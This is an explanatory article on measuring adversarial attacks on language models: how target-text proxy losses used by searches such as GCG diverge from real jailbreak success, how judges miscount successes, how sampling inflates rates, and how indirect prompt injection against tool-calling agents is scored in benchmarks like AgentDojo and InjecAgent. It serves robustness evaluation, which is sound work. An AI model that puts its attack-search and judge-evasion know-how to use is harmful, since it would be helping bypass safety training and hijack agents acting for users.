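# When proxy losses predict the success of attacks on language models

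## What a proxy loss is and why attack searches use one

An adversarial attack on a language model is an input built to make the model do something its developers trained it not to do or its user never asked for. People can and do write such inputs themselves, but a thorough test takes too many attempts to write them all by hand, so researchers use a search program. The program proposes candidate inputs, scores them, keeps the best and repeats, often for hundreds of rounds. Both attackers and the people who evaluate a model's robustness before its release run these searches.

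A tester wants to know how often the attacked model misbehaves, and can only find out by letting the model write responses and judging them. Most searches instead compute the probability of a text the tester chose beforehand, usually the first few words of a compliant answer, which takes much less computation. A score based on this probability is a proxy loss (in machine learning, a "loss" is a number that a program tries to make small). A search can push its proxy loss close to zero and still return an input that fails, and some inputs with a fairly high loss work well. In a robustness evaluation, this mismatch between loss and success makes the main reported result less accurate.

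### How a model writes text and how a program scores it

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a longer text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. Suppose the text chosen as the target has three tokens, and after some input the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. The product is 0.36. The target loss of that input is the negative natural logarithm of the product, 1.02, and it falls towards zero as the target text's probability approaches 1. Some implementations sum the tokens' negative logarithms, as here, and others average them (0.34 in this case), so comparing losses from two papers requires checking which method each used.

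The 0.9 in the example is the probability of the second target token given that the first is already there. The scoring program supplies the first token whether or not the model would have written it, a method called teacher forcing. In free generation, the model produces a token, appends it to the input and continues from there. Under greedy decoding it always takes the most probable token, so the same input should give the same response every time. Under sampling it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same input can give different responses on different runs. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, treat the greedy response as an easily computed estimate of the model's most typical output, but warn that a harmful greedy response does not imply harmful sampled ones.

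The target loss has one exact link to what the model writes. If the summed loss is below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the target text has a probability above one half, so each of its tokens does too, and greedy decoding reproduces the text word for word. The loss carries no information about anything after the last target token.

### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants something the developers trained the model to refuse and rewrites or extends the request until the model complies. *TASO* (2025), a paper on one such search, counts a jailbreak as successful when the response answers the request and is harmful.

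In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document that an AI agent reads while working for an innocent user. The attack succeeds if the agent follows those instructions. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents wrote new attack algorithms, tests a harmless version where text in the untrusted part of the input has to make the model output the word "Hacked".

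### The real aim and its substitute

Take a model whose developers, for some reason, trained it to refuse questions about origami, and a user who wants to fold a paper crane. A great many responses would count as success: numbered steps, a chatty paragraph, a poem with the folds in the right order. The attacker does not mind which. The real aim is therefore to find the input that makes the total probability of all successful responses as large as possible. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, write this as minimising

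−log Σ p(y | input), with the sum over every response y that counts as success.

*TASO* defines the attack's aim as the probability that an evaluator accepts the response, given the randomness of decoding. Geisler and colleagues define it as the expected reward over the model's responses, with the reward assigned by a judge. The judge is a rule, classifier or language model that decides whether a response counts as a success. If it returns only 1 or 0, these are all the same quantity, apart from a possible logarithm.

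Nobody can compute an attack's exact success probability, which is the total probability of every response a judge would accept. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and responses of 512 tokens, there are 10^2560 possible sequences, and nobody has a list of the acceptable ones. A tester can estimate the total by generating some responses and counting successes, which works well for an attack that is already good but badly at the start of a search. If an input succeeds once in a thousand tries, a batch of 100 responses contains no success about nine times in ten. Nearly every candidate therefore scores zero, and the scores don't show which candidates are slightly better than others.

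Hence the substitute, which is to minimise

−log p(target text | input).

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) set the pattern that most later work follows in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their target text is an opening that agrees to the request and repeats it, such as "Sure, here is how to fold a paper crane". They reasoned that a model that begins this way will probably go on to answer. They decided against using a complete answer because it would fit only one request and would prescribe one answer where many would do. They included the repetition to rule out ways of lowering the loss without a successful attack. If the target were only "Sure", an input that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also get a low loss.

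Zhu and colleagues point out that the probability of a response's opening is the sum of the probabilities of every full response that begins with it. Some of those responses are failures, so the objective of making the opening likely is misspecified, because an attacker can meet it in full without succeeding. The objective is also overconstrained, because the sum leaves out successful responses that begin differently.

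*Breadth Beats Depth* (September 2026) still scores its candidates by the negative log-likelihood of an affirmative opening, averaged over a set of training requests. *Snare* (2026), which proposes a defence, treats this loss as the common core of attacks that append a suffix to the request, and describes it as a differentiable proxy for the attacker's actual goal.

### What the substitute saves

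Attack searches use a proxy loss mainly because it takes less computation than generating and judging full responses. A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, returns next-token probabilities for every position of a text in one pass. Suppose a search has 256 candidates and a 20-token target text. Because the target tokens are fixed in advance, the program can append them to each candidate and read off all 20 probabilities from a single pass. That makes 256 passes, none of which has to wait for another. Generating a 512-token response takes 512 steps in a row, because the model needs each token before it can produce the next. Across the 256 candidates, that makes 131,072 steps, and a judge must then evaluate 256 responses.

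The saving in time is smaller than the saving in steps, because a scoring pass handles many tokens and a generation step handles only one, but it is still large. Geisler and colleagues timed an attack on Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, on a single high-end graphics processor. Scoring 512 candidates against a 26-token target took about 1.2 seconds, roughly the same time as generating one 128-token response. At their measured 1.3 seconds per round, a run of 500 rounds takes about 11 minutes. Generating a response for every candidate, one after another, would take about 85 hours. Generating in batches would be much faster, so the 85 hours is best read as an upper bound.

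The target loss also has a usable gradient. A program can differentiate the loss with respect to the input tokens to estimate roughly which replacements would lower it. In the same timings, this took about a tenth of a second. A judge's yes or no on a finished text provides no direct gradient, although Geisler and colleagues estimate one from sampled responses and their scores.

Two well-known searches handle this trade-off in opposite ways. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), the method of Zou and colleagues, scores candidate prompts only by their target loss. It uses gradients to propose single-token replacements, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and needs access to the model's weights. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP (tree of attacks with pruning), which scores responses instead. One language model writes candidate prompts in ordinary prose,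 another drops the unpromising ones, the attacked model answers the rest, and the second model rates the answers. TAP has no target text and only needs to be able to query the attacked model.

GCG tries far more inputs than TAP. A GCG run of 500 rounds with 512 candidates each scores 256,000 inputs. Mehrotra and colleagues reported that TAP had a 90% success rate against GPT-4, a leading model at the time, with an average of 28.8 queries per request. TAP also uses predictions to save queries, because its first round of pruning rates a prompt before the attacked model has seen it. When they switched pruning off, the number of queries nearly doubled, while the success rate stayed within 12% of the full method's.

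### Consistent objectives

Researchers who attacked image classifiers ran into the problem of the wrong objective years earlier. These attacks alter an image slightly so that the network mislabels it. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) used an objective that is zero or negative exactly when the classifier assigns the label the attacker wants. They found that the choice of objective can greatly affect how well an attack works.

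In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences and got past all of them. Several of the original evaluations had fallen short partly because they optimised a poor proxy for attack success. The paper calls a loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. To test for this, it suggests imagining an optimiser that always finds the best possible value of the loss, and asking whether the attack must then succeed. If the attack could still fail, the loss is not consistent. The paper distinguishes inconsistency from the more familiar problem of a loss that is hard to optimise. A better optimiser solves that problem but does not make an inconsistent loss consistent.

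The target loss does not pass. Go back to the paper crane, with made-up numbers:

- Input A gives the target opening a probability of 0.60, but only a tenth of the responses that start that way contain real instructions. Another 2% of all responses give instructions after a different opening. The attack succeeds 8% of the time, and the target loss is 0.51.
- Input B gives the opening a probability of only 0.05, and four fifths of those responses follow through. Another 30% of all responses succeed with other openings. The attack succeeds 34% of the time, and the target loss is 3.00.

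A search that minimises the target loss keeps A.

Consistency is easy to achieve for image classifiers because a single pass through the model produces all the scores that determine success. For language models, success depends on text the model has not yet written. Geisler and colleagues, who apply the term to attacks on language models, argue that the expected reward is consistent given enough samples. They concede that their practical estimate, which uses a few responses per round, is not strictly consistent.

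### Three uses of the same number

An inconsistent loss may still be good enough for some uses. Researchers can use a loss to guide a search from one round to the next, to choose the best of the finished candidates, or to report robustness in a results table. Zou and colleagues used the target loss in all three ways, and the evidence for each is different.

An inaccurate proxy loss does the least harm when it guides the search, because a later round can repair a bad step. Geisler and colleagues examined the steps within GCG's rounds on Llama 3 8B, with 50 test requests, to find where the target loss hurts the attack. Its gradient was good enough for proposing replacements, provided that an objective based on actual responses chose among them. They suspect this is because GCG draws so many varied candidates per round that some are good regardless. Even random proposals beat ordinary GCG by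 a wide margin when the response-based objective chose among them.

The proxy loss is less reliable for choosing the final prompt, at least when the attack has to work on other models. Zou and colleagues kept the prompt with the lowest loss after 500 steps and tried it on commercial models not used in the search. In the run they plotted, success on those models rose during the first half, while the loss dropped steeply, and then began to decline as the loss levelled off. They saw signs of overfitting to the models used in the search. In that run, a prompt from around the midpoint would probably have worked better on the commercial models than the one with the lowest loss.

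A mistake does the most harm in reporting, because no later step corrects it. Geisler and colleagues warn that treating low attack success under the usual objective as a measure of robustness may grossly overestimate it. The loss is a fair measure of success when success means only producing the target text. In one experiment by Zou and colleagues, the model had to output an exact string. On Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, GCG reached a loss of 0.1 and succeeded on 88% of strings. An older search called AutoPrompt reached a loss of 0.5 and succeeded on 25%, and two other searches with losses above 2 never succeeded.

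Even then, the choice of loss for the table matters. *Claudini* compares attacks on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The target text is a complete "safe" verdict. TAO, I-GCG and MAC are existing methods in the GCG family, and AI agents wrote the other two.

| Method | Loss on the one training request | Loss on 40 held-out requests | Success on held-out requests |
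|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| I-GCG | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| MAC | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| Agent-written, run 2 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |
| Agent-written, run 1 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |

Ranking the five methods by held-out loss gives exactly the order of their success rates, while ranking them by training loss puts the two most successful methods last. Five methods on one model is weak evidence, though, and it helps here that the target text covers the whole output, which it doesn't in an ordinary jailbreak. For their own jailbreak tests, where the target covered only the opening of the output, Zou and colleagues tabulated success rates but not the loss.

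## Measuring success in free generation

Testers can only find out how far to trust a proxy loss by comparing it with measured success. To measure success in free text, they decide what counts as success, rebuild the input exactly as the deployed model would receive it, let the model write a full response, apply a judge, and check a sample of the judge's verdicts by hand. They also have to choose how many responses to generate for each input, which can change the result more than the choice of attack does.

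### Deciding what counts as success

Without a definition of success, nobody can tell whether a judge is right. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the judge as an imperfect stand-in for a separate success criterion, which the tester has to write down first. That criterion can be precise and still be bad. They give the example of defining an undesirable response as one containing the word "hibiscus", which any program can check but has nothing to do with safety.

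Published definitions of success differ. Zhu and colleagues count a response as a success only if it agrees to the request, gives a complete answer and is faithful to what the user wanted, meaning on topic, detailed and realistic. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judges, rated willingness to comply on a five-point scale and counted everything from partial compliance upwards, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count. If the model that refuses origami questions instead gave twelve confident folding steps that don't work, the audit's labellers could count the response as a success, but Zhu and colleagues would not. The stricter definition suits testing whether an attacker gets anything useful, while the looser one suits testing whether the refusal training held.

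The test requests need the same scrutiny. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 requests that an earlier benchmark presented as violations of AI companies' usage policies. Without any attack, these requests already "succeeded" 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model. Some only asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, the reviewers judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly allowed. Running every request once without an attack is an easy way to find such cases.

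### Rebuilding the input

Chat models receive a conversation as one sequence of tokens. A chat template, which differs from model to model, inserts special markers to show where the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's message and any tool output begin and end. If a search leaves out the template, or uses a different system prompt from the deployed one, it optimises the attack for an input that the deployed model will not receive.

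Searches that edit tokens directly, as GCG does, can also find a low loss for a token sequence that the model never receives in the actual attack. An attacker can only submit text, which the model's tokeniser splits into tokens again, and the second split may not match the first. Suppose the vocabulary contains "pap", "er" and "paper", and the search ends with "pap" followed by "er". As text, this reads "paper", which the tokeniser turns into the single token "paper", so the model receives a sequence that the search never scored.

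In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) met this problem when they adapted GCG to attack AI agents. They added a filter that decodes each candidate to text, re-encodes it and rejects it if the tokens have changed. They also allowed only printable ASCII characters, so that the attack would remain intact in the data formats in which agents receive documents.

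The last token of an attack may also merge with the characters that follow it, so a filter that checks the attack alone can miss a change that occurs in the full prompt. For the final measurement, it is safest to save the attack as text, insert it into the full prompt and tokenise the whole prompt again. The tester can then recompute the target loss. If it differs clearly from the value in the search log, the tester has not rebuilt the input that the search found.

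### Generating the whole response

Many failed attacks look like successes for the first twenty tokens. For example, the model generates the introduction to a guide to folding a paper crane, then stops or adds a disclaimer and declines. Zhu and colleagues therefore let their models generate up to 512 tokens, and note that recognising a real success often requires reading hundreds of tokens.

The limit on response length affects the measured success rate, so comparisons need the same limit throughout. The paper that introduced HarmBench, a widely used set of test requests with its own judge, reports that measured success fell as the attacked model produced more tokens. Chouldechova and colleagues think it plausible that the judge's error rate changes with length. They also cite a study in which the judge accepted very short responses made up entirely of end-of-text or unknown-word tokens,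 which the researchers had to filter out.

### Four kinds of judge

The simplest judge checks whether the response begins with the target text. This takes almost no compute, but it only tests what the target loss already measures.

Another simple rule counts a response as a success if it contains no refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Gibberish passes this test, as does an answer to a different question. The rule can also count a full set of instructions as a failure because it includes an apology.

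A trained classifier takes the request and the response as input and outputs yes or no for whether the attack succeeded. HarmBench includes one, fine-tuned from Llama-2-13B, an older open-weight model. A graded rubric is used to score how much the response helps with the request, and the tester chooses the minimum score that counts as success. StrongREJECT, for example, gives a score between 0 and 1.

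Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, compared a refusal-phrase rule with GPT-4o's verdicts. They call the rule "prefix-based", although it checks for refusal phrases and not for the target opening. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, GCG's success rate against Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, was 93.3% by the rule and 62.6% by GPT-4o's verdicts. Against Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 68.7% and 39.9%. The rule was useless on the larger GPT-OSS-20B, whose written reasoning rarely contains the listed phrases. The success rate on that model was 4.0% by GPT-4o's verdicts.

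The choice of judge also affected whether a new method looked like an improvement. Tan and colleagues tried a variant of GCG that sometimes accepts a candidate with a slightly higher loss. With the variant's better setting, the success rate on Llama-3.2-1B as judged by refusal phrases rose from 68.7% to 73.6%, while the rate as judged by GPT-4o stayed the same within measurement error. They did not check GPT-4o's judgments against human labels, so its figures can't be treated as ground truth either.

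To compare judges with people, Zhu and colleagues ran GCG against four models with 50 harmful requests, labelled the 800 responses by hand, and gave the same responses to three existing judges and one they had written. On Gemma-2, a Google model, about 10% of the attacks actually succeeded, but the existing judges' estimates reached nearly 40%.

No judge mistook a direct refusal for a success. The errors came from incomplete responses, which introduce the requested content but never provide it, and from unfaithful ones, which change the subject or treat the request as a joke. For example, a model asked how to fold a paper crane might say it will give full instructions, then explain how to fold up a construction crane for transport. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the judges' developers had worked with older models, which mostly either refused outright or gave harmful answers. Newer models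 more often begin by agreeing to the request and then give an incomplete or unfaithful response, for reasons related to the target loss.

This is how often each judge agreed with the human labels:

| Judge | How it works | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Llama-3.1 | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Trained classifier | 93.5% | 84.5% | 92.5% | 76.0% |
| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B with instructions, yes or no | 93.0% | 84.0% | 88.0% | 77.0% |
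| StrongREJECT | Trained model, graded score | 94.5% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 82.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues' judge | Llama-3.1-70B, reasons before deciding | 94.0% | 93.0% | 94.0% | 86.0% |

Agreement with the labels can make a judge look better than it is when successes are rare. About 10% of the Gemma-2 responses were true successes, so a judge that marked every response as a failure would agree with the labels about 90% of the time, more often than any of the four judges. The comparison also slightly favours the last two rows, because Zhu and colleagues set StrongREJECT's cut-off at the value that worked best on these same 800 responses and wrote their own judge to correct the faults they had found in the others.

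*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports worse results for the judges. People labelled 6,642 responses from five attacks on four open-weight models, and four judges, including the HarmBench classifier and Meta's LlamaGuard-3, rated the same responses. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. Changing the cut-off score for harmfulness did not help. For responses from Llama-3.1-8B, the judge JailJudge scored a harmful response above a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Taking a vote among judges did not help either, because they were almost unanimously wrong on some requests.

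That result covers only hard cases, because the labellers saw only responses that StrongREJECT had already accepted. This left out the plain refusals that judges handle well, so the same judges would score much higher on everything an attack produces. But a reported success rate is made up of the responses a judge accepts, so errors among those responses distort the rate.

### Checking the judge by hand

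Chouldechova and colleagues write the effect of judge errors as a formula. Let a be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. Then, on average,

reported rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Suppose a hypothetical judge accepts 90% of real successes and 20% of failures. If the true success rate is 60%, the reported rate would be 62%. If the true rate is 10%, the reported rate would be 27%, and two thirds of the accepted responses would be failures. The judge is much less accurate for a robust model than for a weak one because a robust model produces many more failures that the judge can wrongly accept.

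Judge errors that differ between models can also make two equally safe models look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. It counts too many responses as successes for one system and too few for the other, so the reported rates are 60% and 46%. In a real case they mention, two judges often mistook the distinctive safe responses of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They therefore recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each attacked model and each attack.

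With hand labels, a tester can turn the formula round:

a = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Correcting the reported success rate for the judge's errors requires labels for responses the judge rejected as well as those it accepted. Many audits label only the accepted responses, since the rejected ones are numerous and mostly plain refusals. Labels for accepted responses give the judge's precision, the share of accepted responses that are real successes. Multiplying the reported rate by the precision removes the false successes but does not restore the real ones the judge missed, so the result is too low on average if the judge missed any.

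Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, had two people check 400 responses that StrongREJECT had accepted. Precision was 59% for single greedy responses and 54% for cases in which the judge had accepted only one of many sampled responses to a request. The 59% figure does not fit their corrected results. Correction lowers one rate from 25% to 20%, which implies a precision near 80%, whereas a precision of 59% would have lowered it to about 15%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* has a similar inconsistency. It reports a number of harmful responses that is 22% of the total, but gives the percentage as 78%. A tester who needs a precision figure should measure it on the models and attacks being tested.

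Even a small check helps if the tester accounts for the sample size. If 30 of 50 accepted responses are real successes, the estimated precision is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 74%.

Precision matters most when an attack makes thousands of attempts, because every attempt is another chance for the judge to wrongly accept a response. Best-of-N, an attack that sends randomly altered copies of a request, made up to 10,000 attempts per request in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. In the case plotted there, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, and the lowest after correction for precision. Collecting more than one accepted response per request reduces the problem. At a precision of 54%, one accepted response leaves a 46% chance that the attack never worked. With three accepted responses, that chance falls to about 10% if the judge's errors are independent,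 though they may not be for responses to the same request.

A search that uses a judge to choose its candidates can exploit that judge's mistakes, so the tester should measure the final success rate with a different judge. Beyer and colleagues did this for Geisler and colleagues' response-based version of GCG, using the HarmBench classifier in the search and StrongREJECT for the reported figures. Judges built on language models can also be inconsistent. *The Great Pretender* (2026) examines how a judge's verdicts vary with its sampling temperature (which controls how random the output is) and with the number of times it rates the same response.

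### One response or many

An attack success rate can be the share of requests for which the greedy response, one sampled response, or at least one of k sampled responses succeeds. Papers report all three under the same name, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that many don't specify which one they report.

Greedy responses and single samples tend to have similar success rates. Across all of Beyer and colleagues' experiments, greedy responses succeeded 16.4% of the time and single samples 14.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two can differ a lot for an individual request, because the greedy response either succeeds or fails and so cannot show, for example, a 5% chance of success under sampling.

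Allowing many samples changes the result far more. If each sample has a 5% chance of success, the chance that 20 independent samples all fail is 0.95^20, or 36%. At least one therefore succeeds 64% of the time. In general, for a chance p per sample, the chance of at least one success in k samples is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that this formula undermines. On Llama 2 13B, Huang and colleagues had reported an 89% success rate for their method, which varies the decoding settings, against 31% for GCG. But they generated only one response per request for GCG, while for their own method they generated 392 and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. With 392 tries, a request with a 1% chance of success per response has about a 98% chance of at least one success.

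Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2. The success rate of a single response stayed around 20% under almost all decoding settings, deviating only at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 samples rose clearly with temperature. Raising the temperature made many requests less likely to succeed, but it moved others from practically no chance of success per sample to a small one, which gave them a much larger chance of at least one success in 49 samples.

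An attack scored on its best of k responses therefore needs to be compared with resampling the unmodified request k times. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled Llama 2 7B 50 times per request at a temperature of 2.0 and got at least one success on 83% of the 160 requests described earlier. The best of 17 published attacks had scored 88% on the same model, under a slightly different judge. Many of the 160 requests were fairly harmless, so 83% probably overstates what resampling can do. Beyer and colleagues, who used clearly harmful requests on Llama 3.1 8B, found that resampling worked best at a temperature near 1.0, because the text became incoherent at higher temperatures.

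Beyer and colleagues measured both kinds of rate for five attacks on four models, with 100 HarmBench requests and StrongREJECT as the judge. These are their results for GCG and for the version by Geisler and colleagues, called REINFORCE-GCG:

| Attacked model | GCG, 1 sample | GCG, 50 samples | REINFORCE-GCG, 1 sample | REINFORCE-GCG, 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 73% | 37% | 84% |
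| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 65% | 37% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers, a defence | 3% | 12% | 4% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to return to refusing after a compliant opening | 6% | 37% | 12% | 54% |

Under GCG, Gemma 3 1B looks safer than Llama 3.1 8B with one sample and less safe with 50, but with only 100 requests, these gaps of 7 or 8 points could be due to chance. The REINFORCE-GCG columns are clearer evidence that the comparison depends on the number of samples, because the two models tie at one sample and are 16 points apart at 50. The last row matters most in practice. A tester who took one sample per request under GCG would report a 6% success rate, although the attack succeeds on more than a third of requests within 50 samples.

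Readers cannot calculate the 50-sample column from the one-sample column, because the formula applies to a single request with a fixed chance of success per sample, and requests differ. For GCG on Gemma 3 1B, the one-sample rate is 25%, from which the formula predicts success on practically every request within 50 samples, but the measured rate is 73%. If twenty requests each have a 5% chance per sample, 64% of them should succeed within 20 samples. If one of the twenty always succeeds and the others never do, the average is also 5%, but it stays at 5% however many samples the tester draws. Applying the formula to an average never underestimates the success rate and usually overestimates it.

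The remedy is to estimate each request's chance of success and then average, which takes many samples. Feng and colleagues devised a method called SABER that needs fewer. According to *The Great Pretender*, SABER uses a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and can use 100 samples to predict the success rate within 1,000 samples.

The right k depends on how many tries the attacker gets. An attacker using a chat window can regenerate the response many times, but an attacker whose email an agent reads only once gets a single try. A tester who keeps every response and verdict can later compute the success rate for any smaller k.

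### How uncertain a success rate is

A success rate measured on 50 requests is imprecise. If 5 of 50 attacks succeed, the estimate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 22%. Drawing 20 samples for each request gives 1,000 responses but not 1,000 independent trials, because responses to the same request tend to succeed or fail together. A confidence interval for the average over requests therefore has to treat the request as the unit. The search also adds variation. Tan and colleagues ran each attack ten times with different random seeds and reported standard deviations of 2 to 5 percentage points.

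An attack that never succeeds in 50 independent trials could still have a true success rate of about 6%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)^50, which falls to 5% when p is 5.8%, so 5.8% is the 95% upper bound on the true rate. A common shortcut approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of trials. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 trials without a success.

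The meaning of the bound depends on what the trials were. If they were 50 samples for one request, it limits the chance of success per sample for that request. A 5.8% chance per sample would still give an attacker a 70% chance of at least one success in 20 more tries. If the trials were single greedy responses to 50 different requests, the bound limits the share of similar requests on which the greedy response would succeed, but it doesn't limit the chance of success under resampling. Fifty greedy responses to the same input count as one trial.

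The calculation also assumes that the judge recognises every success. If it misses one in five, the upper bound rises from 5.8% to 7.3%.

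## Measuring success when the goal is a tool call

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a calendar, an email account or a payment service. When an attack aims to make the agent use a tool, a tester can often check the outcome with a short program instead of a judge, for example by looking for a new event in the calendar after the run. Many evaluations instead count an attack as successful if the agent promises to act or names a tool in its output, which overstates how often the attack works. Other faults make an agent look safer than it is. An agent that can't write a valid tool call never carries out the attacker's instruction, so it appears perfectly robust in the results.

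### From text to action

The model itself only writes text. The developer puts a description of each tool into the model's input, with the tool's name and the arguments it takes. To use a tool, the model writes a call in a fixed format, usually JSON, a common notation for structured data. To put a lunch in a calendar, it might write:

`{"name": "create_event", "arguments": {"title": "Team lunch", "date": "2026-10-09", "start": "12:00", "end": "13:00"}}`

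A parser, an ordinary program, searches the output for a call and reads it. If a bracket or closing tag is missing, the parser may find no call, and no tool runs. A schema check then uses the tool's definition to check that a tool of that name exists, that the required arguments are there, and that each has the right type. If the call passes, the agent's software runs the tool. The tool changes the environment, here by adding an event, and returns a result, which the software appends to the model's input. The model then writes another call or its final answer.

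Some parsers are stricter than others, so the same output can trigger an action in one product and be harmless text in another. *ASA* (2026), which proposes a way to make models call tools more reliably, scores each call's format, tool name and arguments separately. In one of its examples, the output looks like a call but lacks consistent closing tags, so a strict validator can reject it. Testers therefore need the deployed agent's parser and schema check, just as they need the deployed model's chat template for a jailbreak test.

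### One set of runs, five success rates

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the shared notes from Tuesday's meeting. Someone has added a line to the notes that tells the agent to put a team lunch in the user's calendar for Friday, from 12:00 to 13:00. Here are made-up results from 100 runs:

| What happened | Runs | Says it will act | Names the right tool | Valid call | Right arguments | Lunch in calendar |
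|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ignored the line | 35 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Agent promised to add the lunch, then made no call | 16 | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Call had broken JSON or no end time | 9 | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| Call gave the wrong day | 13 | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| Calendar asked the user to confirm, and nobody did | 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Agent announced the lunch and added it | 19 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
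| Agent added the lunch without mentioning it | 3 | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Success rate** | **100** | **62%** | **49%** | **40%** | **27%** | **22%** |

The attacker wanted a lunch in the calendar, so the attack success rate is 22%. The other columns help show where attempts fail, but reporting one of them as the success rate would overstate it, by almost a factor of three for the first column. The first column is also the closest to what many searches optimise. In Hofer and colleagues' version of GCG, for instance, the target text is a sentence confirming the attacker's goal rather than the tool call.

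A run can meet a later criterion without meeting an earlier one. Three of the runs above added the lunch without saying so, so a judge looking for stated intentions would miss them. A strict comparison of arguments can also reject a call that works. If the reference call has "12:00", the comparison would reject "12:00 PM", though many calendar tools would accept either. The agent might also add the lunch through a different tool, for example by importing a calendar file.

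The tester also has to specify which change to the environment counts as success. The calendar changed in the thirteen wrong-day runs, so counting any new event as a success would give a rate of 35%. That rate is correct if the attacker only wants to clutter the calendar, but too high if the attacker wants the user at lunch on Friday.

### What the benchmarks count

Published benchmarks measure success at different columns of this table. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has four simulated environments with dummy data: an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The agent works through a user's task by calling tools that read and write this data, some of which contains an injection. Each attacker goal comes with a security function, a fixed program that uses a state check to determine whether the agent has achieved the goal. The checks for user tasks work the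 same way, by comparing the environment before and after the run and, where needed, reading the agent's answer.

An earlier benchmark had a language model judge the runs. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against this because an injection that takes over the agent might also take over the judge. A fixed program avoids this risk because it doesn't follow instructions in the data it inspects.

AgentDojo pairs every user task in an environment with every attacker goal in that environment, which gave 629 test cases in the first version. It measures how often the agent achieves the attacker's goal and, separately, how often it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The benchmark has since changed, and Hofer and colleagues describe it as having over 900 combinations. The version of *AgentDojo* in Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of evaluations, includes extensions by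 the US AI safety institute. Success rates from different versions may not be comparable.

A state check finds only the outcomes its programmer anticipated. For example, a check for an event titled "Team lunch" would miss "Lunch with the team". Some attacks also leave no trace in the environment, such as when the agent opens a web address that contains the user's data, so the tester also needs the record of tool calls. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), which tested 13 models on AgentDojo, describes success as depending on both the final state and this record.

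Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *InjecAgent*, used a procedure that takes less work. They combined 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions into 1,054 cases. They started each case as if the agent had already made the right call for the user, gave it a prepared result containing the injection, and parsed its next action. For 30 of the attacker instructions, the attack succeeds if that action is a call to the harmful tool, even though no tool runs.

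The other 32 instructions are for stealing data, which takes two steps. The agent must first call the tool that retrieves the data, whose result GPT-4 simulates, and then send the data to the attacker. The attack succeeds only if the agent does both. Requiring the second step lowers the success rate more for some models than for others. In the basic setting, Claude-2 took the first step in 26.5% of valid cases and GPT-4 in 32.7%, but the rates for completing both steps were 14.8% and 31.9%.

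Zhan and colleagues describe an attack's success as depending on which tool the agent calls, and don't mention comparing the call's arguments to a reference. Two later papers say they follow InjecAgent but use other criteria. *Breaking ReAct Agents* (2024) uses text patterns to find calls in the agent's output, and counts a success only if the agent calls the right tool with the desired parameters. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, counts a success if a target string, such as the attacker's email address, appears in the arguments of any "action tool", and says that this matches InjecAgent's evaluation.

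Rashidi's criterion is stricter than checking only the tool's name but looser than checking all the arguments. Web search is one of the action tools, so an agent that searched for the attacker's address to check whether it was genuine would count as hijacked. But the string doesn't turn up by chance, since Rashidi ran the 20 scenarios without an injection and found no successes.

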